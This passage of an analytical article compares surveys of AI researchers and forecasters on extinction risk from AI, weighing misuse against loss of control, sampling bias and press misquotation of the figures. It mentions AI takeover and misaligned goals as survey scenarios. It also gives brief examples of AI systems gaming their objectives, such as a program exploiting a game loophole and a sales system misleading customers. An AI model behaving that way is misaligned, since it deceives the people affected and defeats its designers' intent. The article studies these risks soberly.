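| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |
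| AI with the wrong goals (two scenarios) | over 30% each | 46% and 43% |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, which gives a single range for three scenarios and does not make clear which wrong-goals scenario got 46% and which got 43%. For 2023, Grace and colleagues show the wrong-goals results only in a chart, but they report that all eleven scenarios passed 30%. Six passed 50%, and five of those are at the top of the table, so at most one wrong-goals scenario could have passed 50%.

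The same people rated every scenario, so differences between random groups cannot explain the gap of at least 23 points in 2024. But the scenarios end at different points. The one about dangerous groups requires only that they have the tools, even if they never use them, while one of the scenarios about AI with the wrong goals includes the catastrophe itself.

Suppose a researcher sees a 40% chance that a dangerous group uses AI to make an engineered virus in the next thirty years, and a 5% chance that such a group would then cause a global catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe from this misuse is then 2%. If the same researcher sees a 4% chance of a catastrophe from AI with badly set goals, they consider loss of control twice as dangerous. They could still rate the dangerous-group scenario as more concerning, because it describes only the making of the virus, which they think is ten times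 as likely as a catastrophe from badly set goals.

The ranking also changes if only "extreme" concern counts. Dangerous groups then come fifth, biased AI sixth, and the catastrophe from badly set goals seventh. The scenario in which AI reduces the role of humans comes tenth.

### What does "concern" measure?

Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario might concern people because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that their results cannot separate these reasons. Someone who multiplies probability by harm could be equally concerned about a 95% chance of a harm of size 1 and a 1% chance of a harm of size 95, and might call both concerns "substantial".

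The shares also measure how many researchers are concerned, not how likely they think the danger is. In a hypothetical group of ten researchers, seven give a 2% chance to a catastrophic attack with an engineered virus, which they consider enough for substantial concern, and the other three give it 0%. Four of the ten give a 30% chance to a catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals, and the other six give it 0%. More researchers are concerned about the virus (70% against 40%), but its average probability is 1.4%, against 12% for AI with the wrong goals.

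The time limit makes the ratings even harder to compare with the extinction questions. A researcher who expects people to lose control of AI around 2080 could answer 20% to the control question but choose "a little" concern for the next thirty years.

This may help explain an oddity in the 2024 results. About half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, but fewer than half chose substantial or extreme concern for either scenario about AI with wrong goals. If most people who gave at least 10% had such AI in mind and expected the danger within thirty years, one would expect at least as many respondents to choose substantial or extreme concern. Some of them may have been thinking of later dates or other causes. Others may not consider a 10% chance of catastrophe a reason for substantial concern.

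### Do researchers accept the argument about misaligned goals?

Respondents supported Stuart Russell's argument about AI with the wrong goals more than their concern ratings might suggest. The survey's summary of the argument includes the line "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Most of the 2023 respondents rated the problem at least very important, and 57% thought it harder or much harder than other problems in AI. However, respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern, and respondents in both 2022 and 2023 thought the problem more important than those in 2016 had.

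These answers are about a research problem, which can be important without being likely to kill anyone. A program that exploits a loophole in a game's rules and a sales system that meets its target by misleading customers both do what their designers asked for but not what they wanted. A researcher could consider such failures a major obstacle to useful AI and still expect engineers to fix them long before they threaten humanity. ESPAI has no matching question about misuse, so the answers cannot show which danger researchers take more seriously.

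A 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers by Michael and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite, came closer to asking about catastrophe. Of its 327 respondents, 36% agreed that it was plausible for the decisions of AI systems to lead, before the century ends, to a catastrophe no less severe than an all-out nuclear war. This wording seems to exclude terrorists who use AI as a tool. But "plausible" has no fixed probability, so one person might agree at a 1% chance while another disagrees at 5%.

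### What do AI safety researchers answer?

Two surveys published in 2021 asked people who specialise in AI risk for probabilities. One was run by Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep very capable AI from pursuing the wrong goals. He asked researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and several other organisations how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. He also asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended.

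The median answers of his 44 respondents were 20% for too little safety research and 30% for AI that does not do what its deployers intended. The mean for the second question was about 40%. Its higher median makes sense, because AI can fail to do what its deployers intended even after a great deal of research, for example if a company ignores the results. Neither question is about misuse, so the survey can't be used to compare misuse with loss of control.

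Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 75 researchers, including more people who work on policy, for the total probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. Their definition includes catastrophes to which AI only contributes, and futures in which people survive but use AI so badly that humanity falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. They also treated misuse and war as separate AI risk scenarios. The median answer was 10% and the mean 23%. For a catastrophe within fifty years, the median was 5% and the mean 12%.

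Taken together, the two surveys reproduce the pattern in ESPAI, where the narrower question gets the higher answer:

| Survey | Question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | Any existential catastrophe due to AI | 75 | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger | AI not doing what its deployers intended | 44 | 30% | 40% |
| ESPAI 2023 | General question | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
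| ESPAI 2023 | Control question | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The most likely explanation for the difference between the specialist surveys is that different people answered them. ESPAI assigned its questions at random, but each specialist survey invited its own list of people. Of the 27 Bensinger respondents who named an employer, 5 worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the other survey. Those five gave a mean answer of 80%. Excluding them and everyone who named no employer leaves 22 people, whose answers to Bensinger's question have a mean of 28% and a median of 26%. With so few people, chance could easily account for the remaining five-point difference between the means.

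The answer format also differed. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett offered a list of 33 probabilities that began at 0.0001%. Fourteen of them were below 10% and only two were above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. Bensinger simply asked for a probability. Both differences could have made his results higher, regardless of what respondents thought about the causes.

Neither survey represents the wider field. People who already consider AI dangerous are more likely to choose a career in AI safety, whereas only about a tenth of ESPAI's 2023 respondents had thought a great deal about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Bensinger's survey also covers a broader outcome than ESPAI. It would include a comfortable future that falls far short of what was possible, which is neither extinction nor a loss of power as severe as extinction. The gap between the 30% and the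 5% therefore doesn't measure how much more worried specialists are about the same event.

### How do risk experts compare misuse with misalignment?

A more recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked for the probability of catastrophe from each of 24 risks. It questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the answers and reasons that others gave, and can then revise their own.

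The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause harm at five levels of severity over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this for a world that continues with its existing practices and for one that makes "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. These are the mean probabilities of catastrophic harm:

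| Risk | Existing practices | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to cause harm, and "AI misalignment" covers systems that pursue unintended goals. The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks is about four points higher, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 28%, so the difference is well within the uncertainty. With pragmatic efforts, the difference is about three points.

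The "dangerous capabilities" category makes the comparison less clear. It includes abilities such as deception, weapons design and self-proliferation, and its definition covers harm caused by malicious people, misaligned systems or technical failures. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong in both this category and the weapons category. If most experts were thinking of misaligned systems when they gave 21.5%, loss of control would be at least as large a worry as misuse. If they were thinking of criminals and hostile states, misuse would be further ahead.

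The figures are also not shares of a total. With existing practices, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least 10% and the other six at least 5%. These minimums add up to 210%. The total can exceed 100% because one catastrophe can belong to several categories and more than one can happen in five years. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen.

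Each expert also gave probabilities only for risks within their own expertise, so those who know about weapons mostly estimated the danger from weapons, and those who know about misalignment estimated the danger from misalignment. Experts might overestimate the risk they study, or they might have chosen to study it because they already thought it serious. The ESPAI comparison avoids this problem by using random assignment.

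All 272 experts could choose from the full list when they named the three risks that concerned them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (27%), followed by power centralisation (24%). About 22% chose each of the next three risks, which included dangerous capabilities but not misalignment.

How a risk ranks depends on the measure used. False information ranked fifth for average severity, ahead of misalignment, although experts gave it only a 12.8% chance of catastrophic harm. The average includes all five levels of severity, so a risk that will probably do a fair amount of damage can rank above one that is more likely to be catastrophic.

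Even the catastrophes in this study are much smaller than those in ESPAI's extinction questions. A million deaths would be about one in 8,000 people alive, and a cyberattack that cost banks $150 billion would count as one even if nobody died.

### What do researchers name as their main worry?

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 that included an open question suggesting no particular danger: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The survey was sent to 99,516 people with AI papers in a large online archive. The response rate was 7.6%, and 4,260 completed responses were analysed. 3,718 respondents answered the open question in their own words.

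The team sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to as many as three. The most common categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Alignment and control came to 4.0%, and existential risk to 3.4%, or about 126 people. O'Donovan and colleagues present the existential risk figure as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

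But the 3.4% leaves out many people who worry about loss of control, because those who mentioned alignment and control (4.0%) or disempowerment (1.0%) are counted separately. The three categories add up to 8.4%, but some people may be in more than one. Overlaps are fairly common, since all the categories together add up to about 137%. The true share is therefore between 4.0%, the size of the largest of the three categories, and 8.4%, which is still less than the 10.6% for malicious use alone.

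Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few people who wrote about misuse described a specific case, and that the word can become a catch-all when nobody specifies who is misusing AI or how. The team defined "misuse" as incorrect or inappropriate use, separate from deliberate harm. Yet its sample answer for that category is about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds a lot like malicious use. If half of the "misuse" answers were about malicious use, the share for malicious use would be as much as 15.6%. Even then, those answers might have very little to do with mass death, since the ones about malicious use also include complaints about "profit-hungry corporations".

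The categories also mix causes, such as malicious use, with outcomes, such as existential risk. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to kill everyone could belong in both categories. The sample answer for existential risk, "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", also includes loss of control. The counts therefore do not show how many researchers fear extinction from each cause.

### Does the 3% figure contradict ESPAI?

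Only 3.4% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry, but about half of respondents in ESPAI gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment. Portfolio argues that these results are compatible, because someone can consider an extreme risk far from negligible and still worry more about other problems day to day. A researcher might see a 10% chance of extinction in the next few centuries and still write about deepfakes, which are already spreading before this year's elections.

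The two figures are compatible but slightly surprising together. If someone sincerely believes there is a 10% chance that everyone will die, one might expect them to mention it first. Perhaps many ESPAI respondents do not hold their estimates very firmly and would never have thought of a number without being asked. Or perhaps people worry less about dangers that seem distant or that they can't do anything about, even if they consider them fairly probable.

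The difference between the samples is probably not the main reason. ESPAI respondents show much the same pattern, with far more of them choosing substantial or extreme concern for false information than for AI with the wrong goals. Researchers from either survey would probably give a high probability of extinction if asked for one, but mention something else when asked what worries them most.

O'Donovan and colleagues also criticise ESPAI more directly, arguing that asking for a probability of extinction treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The objection about special access is serious for anyone who wants to use the answers as forecasts. The objection about uncertainty is less convincing, because answers to the extinction questions range from 0% to very high probabilities, so the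 disagreement is visible. ESPAI's scenario ratings also include dangers unrelated to extinction.

An open question has its own bias towards whatever comes to mind first, which can depend on recent news or a person's beliefs about the technology. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who think human-level AI is inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who do not. The question format also changed which danger came first. When the same survey let respondents choose from a list of possible harms, their top three were disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

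### Where do the surveys agree?

Three surveys have results for both misuse and loss of control:

| Survey | What the figures measure | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2024 | Share with substantial or extreme concern | 69–72% | 46% and 43% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Mean probability of catastrophic harm in five years | 21% | about 17% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Share who named it as their main worry | 10.6% | 4.0% to 8.4% |

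Misuse is ahead in every survey. The surveys differ in sample, date and format, so the result is unlikely to come from one badly worded question. The lead is proportionally smallest in the only survey that asked for probabilities, which fits the idea that misuse is more familiar and immediate but not much more likely to end in catastrophe.

Loss of control could still be the more likely cause of extinction. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from misuse at 20% and the chance of one from loss of control at 15%. If 1% of misuse catastrophes and 20% of loss-of-control catastrophes would lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment, the chance of such an outcome is 0.2% from misuse and 3% from loss of control. A difference that large is possible, since people could recover from most attacks but perhaps not from an AI takeover. None of these surveys asked how often each kind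 of catastrophe would become permanent.

They make it a little less likely that the ESPAI gap is explained by researchers thinking of almost nothing but loss of control when they considered the dangers of AI. Researchers rated dangerous groups too highly as a concern, and mentioned malicious use too often, for that explanation to fit well. Many of them clearly see misuse as a danger, so they could have included it in their answers to the general extinction question. Whether they did depends on how likely they thought misuse was to cause human extinction.

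The 2023 ESPAI data could give a better indication. Around 640 people should have both rated the eleven scenarios and answered the general question, if the software assigned the two independently. An analyst could check whether their estimates of extinction rise more with concern about AI with the wrong goals or with concern about dangerous groups. If the estimates rose only with concern about wrong goals, that would suggest that people mostly had loss of control in mind, although a general tendency to worry could raise all the answers.

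## How far do the respondents speak for the field, and how reliable are their estimates?

The response rate to AI Impacts' surveys was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. The results could therefore mislead if the researchers who responded were more worried, or less worried, about AI than those who didn't.

Low participation can't easily explain why the question about loss of control got higher answers than the general one. AI Impacts divided the participants between the questions at random, so unusual worry among them would raise the answers in both groups. But low participation could make the 5% and 10% figures unrepresentative of the field's opinion.

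### How different would the missing researchers have to be?

A response rate of 15% is normal for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite Hamilton's analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. But a survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias.

A rough calculation shows that a small difference between respondents and non-respondents could move the median. According to AI Impacts, the answer at the 45th percentile across the three extinction questions in 2023 was 5%, so at most 45% of respondents answered less than that. Suppose exactly 45% did. The median for everyone invited would then drop below 5% if 51% of non-respondents would have answered less than 5%, a difference of only six percentage points between the two groups.

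About 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If 51% of the researchers who didn't respond would have done the same, the overall median would rise to 10%.

A true median of 3% or 10% is quite possible, but a median of 1% would mean that respondents were very unlike the researchers who didn't respond. If about 30% of respondents answered 1% or less, which is a guess based on the probable quartiles, then about 54% of non-respondents would also have to give answers that low for the overall median to fall to 1%.

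### Did worried researchers answer more often?

People who take part in a survey because they care about its subject can give very different answers from everyone else, as the audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* probably did. AI Impacts tried to avoid this by paying respondents $50 and keeping its invitation vague.

The $50 payment helps because it attracts people with no special interest in the subject. AI Impacts concedes that it could do more, for example by offering some people much larger payments and checking whether the extra participants answer differently.

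Some recipients might know that AI Impacts has links to the AI safety community, which could affect who responds even when the invitation is vague. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including the University of Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and none. Every combination had a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. She does not call this a careful experiment, because she was trying to raise the response rate and changed other parts of the email at the same time, but a strong effect would probably have been visible.

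The team also compared different groups' response rates in 2023. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. They were only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate would have reduced their share of respondents to roughly 7%, too small a change to matter much. People who did their undergraduate degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimates.

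For the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compared 406 respondents with a random sample of 399 people who had not responded, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. Such comparisons cover only traits that researchers can look up, so they can't show whether respondents were more or less worried about AI than people who didn't respond.

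The best evidence on whether worried researchers were overrepresented comes from a question about how much respondents had thought about AI before the survey. In 2023, only 7.6% had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive, and 10.3% about the social impacts of such AI. AI Impacts treats the 10.3% as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents from the AI safety community, because anyone who works on AI risk would presumably report a particular interest in the subject.

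Suppose all of those people gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment and were three times as likely to respond as everyone else. Correcting for this would lower the share of answers at 5% or above from about 55% to about 52%, and the median would still be 5%.

Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject also gave a median of 5%. Such people are unlikely to have spent 15 minutes on a survey in order to warn the world about superhuman machines. This is strong evidence against the claim that committed activists produced the result, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of selection, such as pessimistic people being more likely to answer surveys.

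The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. But "optimistic" could mean that they expect rapid progress, and such researchers might consider AI more dangerous as well as more useful.

### Did the questions drive people away?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that asking about extinction this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. If many sceptics also declined, the survey's estimates of extinction risk would be too high.

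Few people gave up once they had started answering, and more than 90% of those who saw any given question in 2023 answered it. The 492 people who opened the survey but answered nothing are a larger potential source of bias. If all of them would have answered less than 5%, including them could have pulled the median below 5%. The median would have stayed at 5% if at least about 110 of them (22%) would have answered 5% or more.

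These people probably did not all leave because the survey mentioned extinction. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer a question, and only the third page mentioned it. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link where people could explain why they didn't want to take part. Only 12 did so, and two of them said one reason was to prevent harm from this kind of research, such as attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve replies from thousands of people are too few to estimate how common that reason is.

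Dietterich also objected to questions that require respondents to assume HLMI will exist. His objection applies only to the long-run value question, not to the extinction questions.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained to Scientific American that the survey encourages speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. A more specific question would be easier to interpret but would not necessarily get lower estimates, since the question about loss of control comes closest to naming a mechanism and got the highest ones.

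Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and regards AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies the movement, said that some people in AI feel its focus on extinction comes at the expense of other issues. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause human extinction, and that her colleagues hold varied views. AI Impacts adds that funding for this work has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents.

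The 2023 team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised answers, which makes it hard to skew the calculations towards a funder's opinion. Funding may still affect which subjects are surveyed. A group mainly worried about discrimination or jobs would probably have asked more about those.

### Who counts as an AI researcher?

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said in the same article that she had ignored her invitation to the survey, as she generally does when strangers ask her for more work. She suspects that surveys like this attract people with less email to answer or a strong wish to be heard, and therefore more junior people.

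Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues compared respondents and non-respondents to their 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors. Respondents had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite that work, and were more likely to work at universities. These differences remained when the team considered several characteristics together (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022).

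But having too many junior respondents would distort the extinction estimates only if junior and senior researchers disagree. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome. Mitchell was also talking about how much wisdom goes into the answers, which is harder to measure, and similar averages among junior and senior researchers don't settle it.

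She also objected that AI Impacts leaves out AI ethics conferences, such as FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society). People who publish there may have thought more carefully about the social effects of AI than people who design faster training methods. They might also give much lower probabilities of extinction, because some of them consider the subject a distraction from present harms.

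Adding them would probably not change the median much. If they had made up 5% of the 2023 sample and had all answered 0%, about 52% of answers would still have been 5% or higher. Mitchell's objection is stronger when applied to calling the respondents "AI experts". They published at six technical venues, and no one has shown that they are the right group to consult about what AI will do to society.

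Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks the 2024 round probably under-represents researchers at frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable systems, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. The list might leave out a researcher who works with an unreleased model every day. Authors on the list may know a lot about one part of machine learning but little about the latest systems.

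It is hard to tell which way this biases the results. In 2023 AI Impacts found medians of at least 5% both among people in industry and among those in universities, but most companies are not frontier laboratories. SMARTmania describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, puts the chance of human extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda puts it at 10% or more. The interviewers found people through their own contacts and acknowledge that safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews can't show what the average employee thinks.

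### Did only a handful of people answer?

Critics of the 2022 survey have also argued that its best-known numbers come from very few people. The 10% median for the question about loss of control came from 162 people, who were 22% of the respondents and about 4% of those AI Impacts invited.

This is a fair objection to sentences such as "738 researchers put the chance at 10%", and a good reason not to make too much of the exact figure. If the answers varied as much in 2022 as in 2023, the 95% confidence interval for the mean of 20.5% runs from about 16% to 25%, and that doesn't account for any bias from who declined to take part.

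Most of the other 576 respondents never received the question about loss of control, so the objection is mistaken if it implies that they saw it and refused to answer. Because the question was assigned at random, the small number of answers makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it upward or downward.

Grace's reply concerns the 2023 survey, in which 97% of respondents answered the long-run value question and 95% answered one of the three extinction questions. Nearly all respondents therefore gave two answers about extinction or something like it.

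That reply does not apply to 2022, when fewer than half of respondents answered either extinction question. Even for 2023, citing the 10% for loss of control alongside the full count of 2,778 respondents makes the sample look about four times as large as it is, because only 661 of them answered that question.

### Are AI researchers good at forecasting?

Even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers could be wrong about the future. Grace and colleagues write that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that studies have found subject experts to be poor forecasters. The respondents also disagree so much that many must be far from the truth.

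A group's average estimate can be more accurate than its members' individual estimates. If 1,000 people guess the weight of an ox, some guess too high and others too low, and the average may be very close. This works when the errors are largely independent. If everyone has read the same articles, or the wording of a question pushes everyone in the same direction, the errors do not cancel, however many people take part. Survey respondents also have no past cases of AI causing human extinction to draw on, whereas people who guess the weight of an ox have seen other animals weighed.

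Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and he would rather fund research into each risk and benefit. AI Impacts doesn't claim that the answers are reliable forecasts, but argues that they are useful because they disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. It also points out that governments already act on guesses about AI when they decide how strictly to regulate it. Both arguments are convincing, but neither is a reason to prefer an estimate of 5% to one of 1% or 20%.

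One way to judge the level is to compare it with the estimates of people who have a record of accurate forecasting. Superforecasters are people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting competitions, mostly on questions about world events. In 2022 Karger and colleagues brought some of them together with experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where they estimated the chance that AI will cause humanity to go extinct by 2100. The table shows the medians that Grace and colleagues report, with ESPAI's 100-year question for comparison:

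| Group | Outcome | Deadline | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88 people) | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | Extinction | 2100 | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| General existential risk experts (15 people) | Extinction | 2100 | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |
| ESPAI 2023 respondents (655 people) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 2123 | 5% | n/a |

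The AI experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', but much less certain. Only some of the tournament's 59 specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risk were AI experts.

The ESPAI question allows 23 more years and includes disempowerment, so someone could consistently give 3% to extinction by 2100 and 5% to the ESPAI outcome. AI Impacts says there is some evidence that respondents put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction. If that is right, their estimate for extinction alone could be close to or below the AI experts' 3%.

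Differences in wording would have to explain a much larger gap between ESPAI and the superforecasters. To match ESPAI, a person who gives 0.38% to extinction by 2100 would have to add 4.6 points for disempowerment and for the following 23 years, which would make these additional outcomes twelve times as likely as extinction by 2100. This is possible, but it seems more likely that superforecasters are less worried than AI researchers.

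It isn't obvious which group to trust. Superforecasters know how rarely dramatic predictions come true and have practice with small probabilities. But they earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and no one has a record of forecasting human extinction. AI researchers know more about the technology, but they may overestimate its importance because they work on it.

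More recent forecasts make it harder to attribute the difference to superforecasters expecting slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey on when AI will complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. That survey wave does not update the 0.38% estimate, and a person can expect AI to improve quickly and still think extinction very unlikely.

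The tournament estimates also provide no evidence about the gap between answers to the general and loss-of-control questions, because they cover all extinction from AI without separating loss of control from misuse.

### How did the press mix up the two questions?

When the 2023 results came out, Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opened with a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". But 5% was the median answer to a question about AI advances in general, and the median for a separate question about human inability to control AI was 10%. The mix-up may have come from one of the article's picture captions, which is about loss of control.

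The mistake would lead a reader to conclude that researchers gave 5% to loss of control alone. The reader might then add something for misuse and war, which the 5% already includes. The mistake looks harmless because it produces a lower number and because it seems natural to think of AI extinction as loss of control. The sentence also leaves out disempowerment.

Other reports misstated the statistics. IFLScience called 5% the "mean prediction" for both extinction from AI in general and extinction from AI within 100 years, but 5% was the median in both cases, and the means were about three times as high. VentureBeat repeated the slip in Grace and colleagues' own text when it wrote that roughly half of respondents gave a "greater than 10%" chance. The correct wording is "at least 10%".

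A more influential claim came from Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology. In 2023 they said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. Their source must be the 2022 survey's question about loss of control, because the 2023 survey's results did not appear until January 2024.

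The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction from loss of control has the right cause and number, since a median answer of 10% means that at least half of respondents gave 10% or more. But the question asked about "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the claim leaves out disempowerment. It also generalizes from 162 respondents to all AI researchers. With so few answers, the share giving 10% or more could easily have been eight points higher or lower by chance.

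Harris and Raskin also wrote an essay with the historian Yuval Noah Harari in the *New York Times* that year. Whether this claim is accurate, there or elsewhere, depends on the cause of extinction it names and the number of researchers it cites. If it refers to future AI in general, "half" is slightly too high for 2022, because the median answer to the general question was 5%. The figure of more than 700 researchers covers everyone who took part in the round, most of whom never saw the question.

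Confusing extinction from AI in general with extinction from loss of control matters less here than in Gizmodo's article. In 2023, nearly the same share of respondents answered at least 10% to each question, so "about half gave at least 10%" is a fair summary of either. The medians differ by a factor of two, so quoting one for the wrong question would double or halve the estimate.

### What is a correct way to quote each figure?

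An accurate sentence gives the cause, includes disempowerment and makes clear whether the number is a median, a mean or a share of respondents. In the table, "extinction or disempowerment" is short for the full outcome in the questions:

| Result | Correct wording |
|---|---|
| General question, 2023 | The median answer from 1,321 AI researchers was a 5% chance that AI advances will cause extinction or disempowerment. |
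| Control question, 2023 | The median answer from 661 AI researchers was a 10% chance that human inability to control AI will cause extinction or disempowerment. |
| 100-year question, 2023 | The median answer from 655 AI researchers was a 5% chance that AI advances will cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years. |
| Long-run value question, 2023 | Assuming that HLMI will exist, 2,704 AI researchers gave a median 5% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. |
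| General question, 2024 | In December 2024, the median answer from AI researchers was a 10% chance that AI advances will cause extinction or disempowerment. |
| Shares, 2023 | Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes such as extinction. |

The sentences for the general and control questions also work for 2022, with 149 and 162 people respectively. "AI researchers" here means people who had published at leading AI venues and chose to answer, and a careful writer would also give the response rate. The 10% median from 2024 is for AI in general, and the one from 2023 is for loss of control. Anyone who quotes both should say so, because they look like the same result a year apart.
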